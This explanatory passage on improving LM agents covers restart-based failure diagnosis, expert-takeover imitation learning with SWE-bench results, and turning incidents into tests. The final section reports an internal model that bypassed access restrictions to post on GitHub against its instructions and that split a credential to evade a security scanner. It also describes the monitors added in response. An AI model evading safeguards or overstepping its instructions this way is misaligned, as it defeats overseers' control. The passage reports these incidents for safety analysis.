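Restarting the agent from different points, as with a failed robot run, can help check which step caused the failure. Suppose the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts that begin just before step 2, but in only 2 of 20 that begin just after it. The drop from 60% to 10% suggests that step 2 was responsible, and the attempts also provide continuations to compare. They need to run on a copy of the files and tools so that they don't, for example, email a real client.

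### A stronger model takes over

A team can also collect data without diagnosing the failure. In DAgger, for example, an expert labels every state the learner visits. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to agents that repair software. A weaker student model starts the task, and a stronger model takes over partway through and finishes it.

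1. The student begins work on a bug.
2. At a turn chosen at random between 0 and 30, the expert takes over. It receives the full history, rewritten in its own format, but no notice that another model produced it.
3. The expert finishes the repair, and the team keeps the run only if the program passes its tests.
4. The team removes runs with long repetitions, such as the same action three times in a row.
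5. The student trains on the expert's steps but not on its own.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it. Unlike DAgger's single-action labels, each correction continues to the end of the task, so the program's tests can check the result. The tests also remove runs in which the expert could not recover from the state the student left.

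The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had already trained on 2,000 complete runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lauffer and colleagues measured how many real software problems this student solved in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
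| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, but also training on the student's own steps | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The fairest comparison uses nearly equal numbers of runs. A student trained on 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs solved 23 more problems than one trained on 2,000 complete expert runs, a gain of 4.6 percentage points, which the researchers report as a relative improvement of 13%. This difference would be about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores were independent, so the 14% relative improvement they report for a smaller student, with 7 billion parameters, is useful support.

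The last two rows show how much data preparation matters. Training on the student's own steps cancelled almost all the benefit in the larger model, even though every run had succeeded, but made no difference in the smaller one. The repetitive runs were under 4% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 points. A successful run can therefore contain behaviour that a team does not want the model to learn.

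Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late takeovers, using 372 corrections and 372 complete expert runs in each group. Students trained on takeovers at turns 0 to 6 solved 31.0% of problems, compared with 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The researchers conclude that later takeovers help more. But the best and worst groups differ by only about eight problems, and even the best scored only 1.4 percentage points above the student without additional training (31.2%), so the result does not settle how far before a failure the expert should take over.

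A late correction, like a human takeover of a car, can show the student how to recover from a fruitless search, but not how it should have searched at the start. Taking over at random times partly addresses this, because some takeovers happen before the first mistake. The researchers propose repeating the process with the retrained student, which will make different mistakes, but they collected only one round of data.

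### From incidents to tests

Failures in real use can reveal behaviour that a team did not know to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for long periods. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access, then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

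In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. OpenAI uses this case to argue that monitoring has to cover the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the failures it had observed into adversarial evaluations. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures. It also reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that after training to reduce this more general weakness, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. It does not report using the incidents themselves as training data.

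Training the model to remember the user's instructions addresses an earlier cause of the failure than training it never to post on GitHub, which would cover only one incident. It could also help in tasks unrelated to GitHub. OpenAI does not report a comparison between the two kinds of training.

OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's actions vary from run to run and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. A single harmless replay is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.
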